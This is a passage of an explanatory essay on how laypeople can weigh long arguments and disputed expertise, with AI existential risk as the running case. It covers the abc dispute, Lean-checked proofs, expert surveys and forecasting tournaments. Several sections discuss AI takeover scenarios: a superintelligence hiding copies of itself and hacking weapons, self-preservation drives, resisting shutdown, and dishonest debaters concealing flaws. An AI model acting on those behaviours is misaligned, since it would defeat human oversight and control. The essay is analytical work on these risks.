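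In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix argued that the next step, Corollary 3.12, has a gap that nobody can repair. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified his theory. Scholze later wrote in a review that the argument for the corollary "is not a proof" (reproduced in the forum thread *Shinichi Mochizuki's ABC Conjecture and Replication Crisis in Maths*). In 2020, a journal of Mochizuki's institute, with him as chief editor, announced that it would publish the papers. A second post on Woit's blog, also titled *Latest on abc*, quotes the number theorist Kiran Kedlaya saying that opinion among mathematicians had hardly changed since 2018.

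Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, takes a third position. He agrees with Scholze and Stix that the proof is incomplete because it compares many versions of a mathematical structure without establishing that more than one exists. But he thinks they were wrong to conclude that there can't be more than one. Mochizuki is trying to put his theory into a form that a computer can check, but his preliminary progress report from April, *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), offers only skeletal code for the disputed step. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* describes a deadlock in which most of the field considers the conjecture open and the theory flawed.

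An outsider can't settle the dispute by reading the papers, but doesn't have to consider both sides equally likely to be right. The critics object to a specific step, and after fourteen years the supporters have persuaded few people outside Mochizuki's circle that it works. This is good evidence against the proof but not much evidence against the conjecture, which could be true even if every existing proof of it fails.

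Nobody in this dispute seems to be hiding anything, but arguments are harder to judge when somebody is. The AI researchers Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found that a dishonest debater can hide a flaw in a long argument so well that an opponent who knows the flaw exists still can't show where it is.

### Trusting a proof that nobody understands

Mathematicians can use a computer to check an argument too long for any person to read. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how Tom Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, with hundreds of pages of reasoning and extensive computation. After years of work, the referees could not certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

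One such system is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in such small steps that a short program, the kernel, can check every one. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released about 17 million lines of Lean code. He said it proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had found the proof with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declared "full confidence" that it was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

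Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge saying that he presented the argument before mastering the mathematics around it. A press report in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes the Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad calling it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Conrad has a point about how mathematicians should work, since they want proofs to explain things, but his objection is not a reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true.

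How far to trust a computer-checked proof depends on exactly what the computer checked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), written a week before Alpöge's release, gives an example of code that seems to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But the code uses a type of number that includes zero in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. OpenAI had recently released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of those 290, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" might have assumed so.

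The Riemann proof avoided this problem because experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. The checking program, or kernel, could also have a bug. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026) mentions one that briefly let through a false "disproof" of another well-known conjecture in the summer of 2026. The remedy is to use several checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in different languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. As with the three arguments about black holes, every checker would have to fail for a false proof to get through.

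Formal recognition takes longer. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for solving the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### Why this won't work for existential risk

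Writing the basic argument about AI in Lean might be useful, because the code would need a single definition of "intelligence", which would make the equivocation that Müller and Cannon complained about impossible or obvious. But Lean would check only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. It would accept either "people will not work out how to give AI systems safe goals" or its opposite as a starting assumption.

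Of the three kinds of failure, a proof checker can make mistakes in the calculation very unlikely, but it can't detect a wrong theory or a model that leaves something out. A formal proof that Castle Bravo would yield 8 megatons could have passed every check, because the mistake was in an assumption about lithium. Matching the formal statement to the real claim would also be harder than in mathematics, because people who argue about AI don't agree on what counts as a goal or as losing control, whereas mathematicians can agree on what a prime number is.

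Arguments about existential risk consist mostly of claims about the world, so readers have reason to be suspicious of anyone who presents the logic as the hard part. A formal derivation of doom, or a mathematical proof that no AI could ever escape control, can be valid without giving any reason to believe its premises.

### When a short reply is enough

Sometimes nobody needs to check a long argument because a short reply defeats it. Suppose an inventor has forty pages of drawings for a wheel that turns forever and also runs a mill. A physicist can reject the design without looking at the drawings or knowing which one contains the mistake, because energy is conserved and the wheel would produce more than it takes in.

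Suppose that roughly one in ten such designs contains a mistake that is hard to spot, and that the chance of a machine made of wheels and weights breaking the conservation of energy is one in a million. A hidden mistake is then about 100,000 times more likely than a working machine, so the physicist would be right to remain unconvinced even if the design looked perfect.

Two things make the reply work:

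1. It rests on something better established than the argument it is meant to defeat.
2. It contradicts a step that the argument needs, or the conclusion itself.

The reply "Inventors of such machines are usually cranks" meets neither condition. It is a reason not to spend an afternoon studying the drawings, but it does not show that the wheel will stop.

A reply can cite a well-established principle and still fail to refute the argument. For example, a heat pump can deliver three units of heat for every unit of electricity it uses. Someone might object that this violates conservation of energy, but the pump takes most of the heat from the air outside. The objection would only refute a claim that the pump creates the extra heat, which the seller never made.

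A principle can also seem better established than it is. Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, once a popular short reply to Darwin, left too little time for natural selection to produce the variety of living things. It contradicted a step Darwin's argument needed, and it came from physics, which had more prestige than biology. But Kelvin had applied well-tested physics to the Earth's interior, which nobody had observed. A short reply is most reliable when people have tested its principle on similar cases.

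### Refusing to be persuaded

Some readers reject long arguments even though they have no reply to them. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander (2013) describes a friend in business who complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments. They would not accept an unwelcome conclusion even when shown a valid argument for it. Alexander thinks this is often wise. He had read fringe books about ancient history and found them convincing, then found the rebuttals just as convincing. He concluded that, on this subject, finding an argument convincing was very weak evidence that it was true.

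His reasoning is sound where it applies. Suppose in some field you would find 90% of good arguments convincing, but also 80% of bad ones. If you give a claim a 10% chance of being true and hear a convincing argument for it, you should raise that chance only to about 11%. A layperson who has just heard a fluent speaker talk about AI for three hours may well be in that position, whether the speaker predicted disaster or ridiculed the idea.

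But this policy justifies only leaving your credence where it was, not lowering it. Someone who says "clever people can argue for anything" and then puts the risk at zero has drawn a conclusion the policy does not support. The policy also applies equally to clever arguments that AI is safe.

Someone who distrusts every argument they find convincing can't learn from the sound ones. In 1939, a layperson with this attitude would have ignored physicists who argued that a single bomb could destroy a city. With an existential risk, events won't correct the mistake in time. It makes sense to be wary of your own judgment in a field where you have repeatedly found both sides convincing, but less sense in a field you have never looked into.

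### Three popular objections to AI risk

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) took three objections that often appear in the media and wrote them out as premises. The premises are reconstructions, not quotations from any one critic. The paper finds all three objections unconvincing, though Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. The reconstructions are still useful because anyone can apply the two-part test to them.

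The first is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now, such as spreading misinformation and invading privacy. On this view, such talk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate and draws politicians towards future systems. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this. They point out that in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. This example covers only one state in one year, and they concede that some distraction is possible.

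Whoever is right about that, the objection contradicts none of the four steps in the basic argument. Concern about AI could distract people from today's problems even if AI is a danger to everyone. The strongest version of the objection is that money and attention are limited, the risk is small, and the same effort would do more good elsewhere. This is a serious argument, but it depends on the risk being small, which needs its own support.

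The second objection is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or malicious. Its proponents say we already have good reasons to guard against those failings, so there is little need to study takeovers by superintelligent machines. Human failings may be to blame for most disasters. But if every oversight counts as a human failing, then the same is true of the dangers of all technology, and the claim doesn't help us decide what to do. Swoboda and colleagues add that people may need to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most.

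This objection does not contradict the basic argument either. The argument's second step, that people will not work out how to give AI systems goals compatible with human welfare, already describes a human failure. The best version of the objection is that ordinary measures such as careful testing, liability and inspections would remove most of the danger. If that is right, Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems is too high. But it depends on how well such measures would work on systems that don't exist yet, so it can't be a short refutation.

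The third objection does contradict a step in the argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give it control of the resources it needs, automate the economy and perhaps give it access to weapons. They could stop at any point. In Steven Pinker's version, the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Switching the system off, the reply with six hidden assumptions, is the last chance to stop.

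There is no catastrophe if people are certain to stop in time, but the premises show only that they *could* stop. Drivers could stop at every red light, and that doesn't tell us how many will. The objection defeats the argument only if people will recognise the danger and act together, and nobody has established that any better than the claim it is meant to refute. Swoboda and colleagues note that no leading AI company joined the 2023 pause. How companies responded to the AI incidents of 2026, which happened after they wrote, is also relevant.

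Their answer to the later checkpoints is less convincing. They say that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems and hide copies of itself around the world. Most of this follows from their definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain. Such a system would be hard to stop if it tried to do those things. The open question is whether people would build one without first seeing weaker systems try the same things and fail.

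Alarmed people also have a short reply: "You can't control something smarter than you." It contradicts the sceptical claim that people will keep control, so it meets the second condition, but it does not meet the first. Humans control chimpanzees, but ordinary officials also control brilliant scientists, because they hold the budgets and the keys. Anyone who uses this reply has to explain why, with AI, people would be more like the chimpanzees than the officials.

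### "It only predicts text"

The earlier chess example showed that writing one piece of text at a time doesn't rule out carrying out a plan, but this objection is often broader. The phrase "stochastic parrots", coined in 2021, suggests that chatbots string words together without understanding them. If it means that they can't do difficult intellectual work, it is no longer tenable. Aaronson (2026) used the phrase ironically in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and had to add a note for readers who thought he meant it. Alpöge played a large part in the proof, but he says Claude far outpaced him towards the end.

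A better version of the reply accepts the proof but argues that less follows from it. Mathematics is unusually easy for AI to practise because a program like Lean can mark every attempt as right or wrong. Nothing can mark attempts to run a company or deceive a government as quickly and easily. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* considers a world where AI models solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. In that world, the third step of the basic argument, that AI systems will be competent enough to gain power, could remain false for a long time.

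The objection can also apply to the first step. A system that has only learned to continue text has no obvious reason to want anything. But developers also use reinforcement learning, and systems that pursue goals are worth money. So "it only predicts text" describes part of how people make these systems and doesn't establish what the finished product will do.

Unlike the complaint about distraction, both versions contradict a step the argument needs. But they rest on forecasts about which skills carry over to other tasks and which motives training produces. Experts disagree about these forecasts at least as much as about the argument, so neither version can settle the matter in one sentence.

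Some people on the alarmed side drew an equally quick conclusion from the same proof. Yudkowsky compared the announcement to a private company's claim to have produced a million tons of enriched uranium. The proof is strong evidence that AI is becoming more capable, but the argument for catastrophe also depends on what goals AI systems have and whether people can control them, and the proof provides almost no evidence about either.

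### "It is science fiction"

An idea's origin does not make it false. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and physicists built them three decades later. Taken literally, this objection does not contradict any claim in the argument.

People who dismiss AI takeover as science fiction usually mean something more reasonable. Films have made a robot uprising easy to imagine, and people tend to find detailed stories more believable than they should, because each added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. A reader who feels that a particular AI takeover is likely, with its secret copies and engineered virus, may be responding partly to the plot. This is a good reason to give any one scenario a low probability, but it doesn't apply to the four steps of the basic argument, which contain no plot.

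The objection can also mean that nothing observed so far supports the fear. This would be a strong point if true, because a theory that fits every possible observation deserves little credence. But it is a claim about evidence, so the person making it has to examine that evidence.

One of the field's best-known thought experiments shows how difficult these arguments can be to judge. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that was asked to prove the Riemann Hypothesis and turned the solar system into computing hardware to help it do so. Both the proof and the conversion of the solar system sounded like science fiction then. The conversion still does, but in 2026 an AI model helped to prove the hypothesis. A sceptic can fairly say that the proof took far fewer resources than in the story, and that a system able to find it did not behave like Bostrom's machine. A defender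 can fairly answer that Bostrom was describing a far more powerful system, which acted on its own and would stop at nothing to reach its goal.

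## Deciding which experts to believe

Readers may work through an argument, test the short replies to it, and still not know whether to accept it. Most people then judge the experts instead.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem. Two experts tell a novice opposite things, and the novice has no opinions about the field that they trust enough to use. Can the novice still have good reasons to believe one expert over the other? A juror who didn't see a crime is in a similar position, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might do the same job for experts:

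1. the arguments they give for their own view and against their rival's
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what people who can judge expertise think of them, including the degrees and posts they have been given
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that people use this evidence. But he argues that using it well requires the expertise that novices lack, and that philosophers should give up on the problem.

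### Judging a debate you can't follow

Much of an expert's argument consists of claims that only specialists can check, such as the claim that a training method stops a model from deceiving its users. But anyone can check whether an expert has answered a particular objection. Goldman suggests that if one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to, the first probably knows more about the subject.

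He warns that quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign, because debaters and coached witnesses can produce them too. Levy goes further and expects well-prepared debaters to seem more convincing than experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. A novice who counts answers can't judge their quality.

For AI risk, written exchanges are more useful than podcasts because readers can list the objections and look for a reply to each. Even readers who know no machine learning can see, for example, that Harms answered the objections one by one in his exchange with Bentham's Bulldog and conceded some points. This is good evidence that Harms understood the objections, but weaker evidence that his replies were right.

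Most people never see an exchange like that. They hear from the experts journalists pick. The science journalist Jon Kåre Time admits in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* (2025) that journalists often can't assess what those experts tell them.

### Counting heads

Suppose you think a claim is 50% likely to be true. An expert then endorses it, and you know that this expert endorses 80% of true claims of this kind and 40% of false ones. Your credence should rise to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. How much a second endorsement adds depends on how the second person came to agree:

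| The second person | Chance of agreeing if the claim is true | Chance of agreeing if it is false | Your new credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes whatever the expert says | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Copies the expert 80% of the time without checking | 80% | 80% | 67% |
| Checks the expert's work and catches some mistakes | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Studies the question separately | 80% | 40% | 80% |

The figures are invented, but the reasoning is Goldman's. A second person's agreement adds no evidence if they would have been just as likely to agree with a mistake. A guru and a thousand devoted followers therefore count as one opinion. Goldman says he wouldn't tell a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks creationists depend more on their leaders.

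In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) replies that Goldman's principle isn't true in general, and gives a qualified defence of going by the number of experts on each side. A follower's agreement can be evidence if the follower is better than chance at choosing whom to follow. Suppose two doctors disagree about your treatment, and you can't tell which is better. Your neighbour knows no medicine and always believes her own doctor, who is one of the two. But she chose him after seeing how both doctors' patients fared, and people who choose that way pick the better doctor 70% of the time. If the better doctor is right in 80% of their disagreements, your credence in her doctor's advice should rise from 50% to 62% (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2).

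Your neighbour's choice of doctor is some evidence in his favour, but her opinion of the treatment adds none, since she would have agreed with him anyway. Nor would you learn anything more from another neighbour who chose him only on her recommendation. Coady draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people decide one after another and copy earlier choices instead of using their own evidence. For example, a long queue outside a restaurant may reflect the judgment of only the first few customers.

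In May 2023, many prominent AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The number of signatures matters less than why people signed. A signature from someone who tried to refute the argument and failed is much stronger evidence than one from someone who followed admired colleagues. The same applies to sceptics, since a hundred people who call chatbots "stochastic parrots" may all be relying on one source.

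Outsiders rarely know how experts reached their views, and Levy doubts that they could judge the process if they did. Scientists have to rely on each other: a biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and co-authors often can't repeat each other's work. Telling healthy reliance from groupthink takes detailed knowledge of the field, and climate contrarians exploit this by accusing climate scientists of groupthink. Either side in the AI dispute can make the same accusation, and it should carry little weight unless the accuser can point to evidence that the other side ignored.

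### Who is an expert on AI catastrophe?

Degrees, academic posts and prizes show what other experts thought of someone. They help filter out people with no training, but in a long dispute people on both sides usually have them. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could endanger civilisation, but LeCun puts the risk of an existential catastrophe below 1%.

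Part of the trouble is that "expert" can mean two things. In Goldman's strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs about a field's main questions and can use them to answer new questions. In a weaker sense, an expert knows the existing evidence and how others have interpreted it. No one has shown that they are an expert in the strong sense on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because events haven't confirmed anyone's answer, but many people are experts in that sense on some part of the question.

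*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) calls people who judge matters outside their field of expertise "trespassers." *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* (Ballantyne and Dunning, 2018) gives the example of Linus Pauling, a Nobel-winning chemist who promoted the health benefits of vitamin C although medical experts denied them. According to a passage by Ballantyne quoted in *On "Epistemic Trespassing" and Intellectual Modesty*, researchers who tested high doses did not find the promised effects, and Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud.

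AI catastrophe spans so many fields that anyone who estimates its overall probability has to make some judgments outside their expertise. Carlsmith's six premises, for example, involve engineering, economics and politics.

| Group | Well placed to judge | Trespassing when they judge |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | What current training methods can produce | Whether governments would react in time |
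| Safety researchers | How systems might acquire unintended goals, and whether tests would reveal them | How quickly businesses will adopt AI |
| Economists | Adoption, competition and incentives | Whether a trained system would resist being shut down |
| Forecasters | How to turn mixed evidence into a probability | Whether a technical premise is true |

Trespassing, or judging questions outside one's own field, isn't always a mistake. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers often have relevant skills and evidence, but that they also need a good sense of how and to whom they should defer. A layperson can look for signs of this. An economist who says that AI will never escape human control should be able to name the technical work they rely on and say why they accept it. A safety researcher who says that AI will transform the economy within two years should be able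 to do the same with research on adoption.

The boundaries between fields can be hard to see. Levy notes that a physicist who denies that humans are warming the climate may look like a trespasser in another field, but climate science uses a lot of physics. It is usually easier to ask which step of the argument an expert is talking about, and whether they have worked on it, than to decide whether they are an "AI expert".

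### What surveys of experts show

Field found two clusters of opinion among the 111 AI experts in his survey. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think future systems won't have their own goals, we can always turn off any that misbehave, and catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect AI to have a drive to preserve itself, and to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

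These clusters are looser than their names suggest. Field found them by linking answers that had a correlation of at least 0.25, which is modest. Among the experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

The average answers show more precisely where the groups differed. On this scale, 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement:

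| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The groups mostly agreed about self-preservation but disagreed widely about the off switch. If these averages are right, their disagreement depends more on whether people could keep control of a system that tried to preserve itself than on whether anyone will build one. The experts answered by January 2025, so their opinions of existing methods may have changed a lot since.

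Experts who knew more about safety research tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. This doesn't show that learning about safety changes people's minds, because most of the few safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the survey, and people who apply for such a fellowship are probably already worried.

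Field also ran a small experiment. Participants answered the same questions before and after reading one of four short texts, three about the dangers of advanced technology and one an ordinary news story about AI. Their opinions barely changed. If scepticism came mainly from unfamiliarity, the texts about danger should have had more effect. But fewer than 30 people read each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a real change.

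AI Impacts' 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. A separate random group estimated the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined.

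The researchers' numbers are therefore rough impressions, and 5% isn't a measurement of the risk. The survey is still good evidence against both the claim that only outsiders take the danger seriously and the claim that experts agree disaster is likely.

### Whether the public is more worried than the experts

AI experts seem to be less worried about AI in general than the public is, though people often imagine alarmed experts trying to warn a complacent public. In a Pew Research Center study from April 2025, 51% of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of AI experts.

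That question covers jobs, privacy and misinformation as well as catastrophe, so it doesn't show that the public accepts the argument about extinction. A person can be very worried about AI without having heard that argument. But the answers do mean that laypeople who play down the danger can't assume they are in the majority, and that experts aren't always the ones who make the subject sound alarming.

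Experts can also oversimplify. In Field's survey, 35% of respondents agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Some may have had detailed answers to all six assumptions behind that reply. But anyone who thought the sentence settled the question was overtrivialising it, whatever their qualifications.

### Money and reputation

Goldman thinks that a novice with nothing else to go on should trust an expert who has no reason to mislead people over one who does. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may exist because companies paid for studies of drugs that already looked promising, but the gap is large enough to justify suspicion.

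This is harder to apply to AI because almost everyone has an interest, and some interests could bias a person in either direction. Employees of AI companies often own shares, which gives them a reason to say that their products are safe. But warning that the technology is dangerous also advertises how powerful it is, and any strict rules that follow may hurt smaller competitors more. Many safety researchers depend on donors who are worried about AI. Academics who have made their names by exposing AI hype would be embarrassed if the danger turned out to be real, and people on both sides earn money from books on the subject.

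It helps to ask how likely an expert would be to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose a company's head of safety would call a new model safe 95% of the time if it was safe and 80% of the time if it wasn't. A reader who starts at 50% and hears "it's safe" should become only 54% confident that the model is safe. If the same person says "it's dangerous", the reader should become 80% confident that it is dangerous (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05)). But if the company sometimes exaggerates danger for publicity, and would call a safe model dangerous 15% of the time, the 80% falls to 57%.

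Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI, so money is a poor explanation for his warnings. A researcher on a safety grant who looks for a dangerous behaviour and reports not finding it deserves the same credit.

Levy points out that climate sceptics accuse climate scientists of chasing grants, and that scientists really do care about money and prestige. The tobacco industry also paid for genuine research into rare causes of lung cancer, and people needed expertise to see that this money was corrupting in a way that government grants were not. Goldman adds that a whole field can share a bias. To attract funding, its members may exaggerate their evidence to outsiders, who will struggle to notice. Machine learning mostly attracts people who think AI is worth building, and AI safety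 mostly attracts people who think it is dangerous, so neither field's average opinion is a neutral reading of the evidence.

An expert's personal interest in a conclusion is a reason to discount claims that readers must take on trust, but not to reject an argument whose steps they can check.

### Track records and intuition

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Few people can calculate when an eclipse will happen, but anyone in the right place on the predicted day can see whether the sky goes dark. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something other people don't.

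An expert's track record has to cover the kind of judgment you are relying on. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces your brake pads. If the new ones work well, the mechanic is good at fitting brake pads, but you still don't know whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, if a company delays an AI model and nothing bad happens, people who demanded the delay and people who thought it pointless can both claim to have been right.

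A short record of correct predictions may also be luck. If 64 commentators each answer six yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, on average one will get all six right, and podcasts will be more likely to invite that commentator than the others.

Huang's *Track Records* uses a computer simulation to show that early luck can mislead a whole community. Simulated scientists estimated how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round they tossed the coin, then combined their own results with the opinions of the scientists whose predictions had been best so far. Although they could all see one another's complete records, they were less accurate on average than scientists who worked alone. Some had good records at first by chance, and the others moved towards their opinions. Once everyone thought much the same, nobody could tell from their records who was best.

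When the simulated scientists waited for 50 tosses before listening to anyone, accuracy improved greatly. Real science is much more complex than tossing coins, and the simulation models experts who influence each other, not a layperson checking their records. But it is still a good reason to be careful with people who became famous for one early prediction about AI. Superforecasters avoid the problem of short records because they have been unusually accurate on many resolved questions, but those questions weren't about human extinction.

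Experts also make judgments that they can't fully explain. Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the quality of an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler add in *Expertise in Decision Making* that this learning requires immediate, accurate feedback. People can develop good intuitions even in an uncertain environment. Poker players can't know the next card, but good decisions win more often over many hands, and the players soon see the results.

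An engineer who has trained hundreds of models may be good at sensing when a training run is going wrong. But neither that engineer nor anyone else has had feedback on whether a superintelligence would turn against people. Yampolskiy's and LeCun's confidence therefore doesn't support their estimates of 99% and less than 1%. Either man could still be right for reasons he can explain, because this limit applies to intuitions, not to arguments with stated steps.

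### When you can't tell who is right

Levy concludes that the five kinds of evidence only help people extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts well-known universities will trust the experts who work there, and someone who trusts a contrarian website will trust the experts it recommends. Both are checking credentials, and more checking won't help the one who started with bad sources. Levy would rather change people's surroundings, for example by widening the reach of more reliable news sources, so that the signs people already use become a better guide to who is reliable.

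This is convincing for deliberately manufactured disputes, because dishonest experts will work to look as good as honest ones. For honest disputes, Levy asks how a novice could settle a question that divides the experts. Readers with a decision to make don't have to settle it, because they can give each expert some weight and see whether the decision depends on the weights.

Suppose one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and another at 1%. Equal weights give an average of 10.5%. A reader who gives the sceptic 90% of the weight still gets 2.9%, which is above the 1% threshold for the $1 billion precaution described earlier. A precaution with a threshold of 20% wouldn't be worth buying with either set of weights. If the threshold were 5%, the reader would have to decide whether the alarmed expert deserved more than about a fifth of the weight, and only then would they need Goldman's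 evidence to set the weights with any precision.

Averaging is also vulnerable to cranks. One who announces a 99% risk and gets 5% of the weight adds about five percentage points to the average, so the reader has to decide whose opinions to include. Goldman's five kinds of evidence are better suited to this than to ranking serious experts. Even Levy accepts that training and citation patterns separate reliable experts from cranks, though not from sophisticated imitators.

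Strong disagreement is a bad reason to choose two experts. If a programme invites Yampolskiy and LeCun, a listener who averages their estimates of existential risk from AI gets about 50%, ten times the median answer in AI Impacts' survey.

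## Finding predictions that can be tested now

Nobody can wait and see whether Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% or LeCun's of less than 1% is right. But people who disagree about the distant future often also expect different things over the next few years. A reader who finds those differences can watch what happens and adjust their credence.

### Turning a distant claim into a near one

"Advanced AI will escape human control" has no date, so nothing that happens this year could contradict it. Neither could anything contradict "people will keep control of AI". A reader can get a test out of either claim in four steps:

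1. Pick one step of the argument, such as the claim that people won't work out how to give AI systems safe goals.
2. Ask what each side expects to see by a particular date if that step is true, and if it is false.
3. Word the prediction so that both sides would agree on whether it had come true.
4. Estimate how much more probable the observation is on one view than on the other.

Questions that test these predictions are harder to word than they seem. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of asking whether an AI will resist being shut down. People who expect dangerous AI may imagine a system holding out against a powerful government, while people who don't may imagine something harmless that only technically counts. The two sides could then agree that an AI had resisted shutdown and learn nothing about their disagreement.

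Many popular tests fail at the last step. If both sides expect AI to do better at mathematics next year, a better score favours neither. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect human-level AI to take a long time without expecting slow progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), because they may think benchmarks are a poor guide to how close it is.

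Making a prediction easier to test can also make it less likely to be right. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out specific hypotheses is useful even if each one is unlikely. A wrong detail in a detailed scenario counts against that scenario but may barely affect the general view behind it.

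### How far one observation should move you

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds.

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, asked 11 AI-risk sceptics to estimate the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic put it at 0.1%, but said it would rise to 1% if METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group concluded by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild".

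A probability of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999, and 1% means odds of 1 to 99, so the likelihood ratio is about 10. The median sceptic also gave the finding a 1% chance of happening. Taken together, these figures imply that the finding has about a 10% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 1% chance if it isn't. (They are medians for a group, so perhaps no single sceptic believed all of them.) The same ratio would affect a reader who started at 5% like this:

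| | Median sceptic | Reader who starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 0.1% | 5% |
| Testers report the finding | 1% | 34% |
| Testers report no such finding | 0.09% | 4.6% |

No finding moves either of them much, because they didn't expect one anyway.

The 11 worried participants, by contrast, gave a median risk estimate of 25% and said it would still be 25% after the finding, which is a likelihood ratio of 1. The reader at 5% therefore has to choose between a ratio of 10 and a ratio of 1. That choice depends on whether AI systems with these abilities would also be common in futures that go well. If developers can make very capable systems safe, such systems would be common in those futures too, and the finding would be weak evidence of danger.

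### The 2022 forecasting tournament

FRI had already tested whether argument could bring the two sides together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on particular risks. The median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing human extinction. The median superforecaster's figures were 2.13% and 0.38%. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

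The tournament also included short-term questions, and 38 of its 172 questions now have known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
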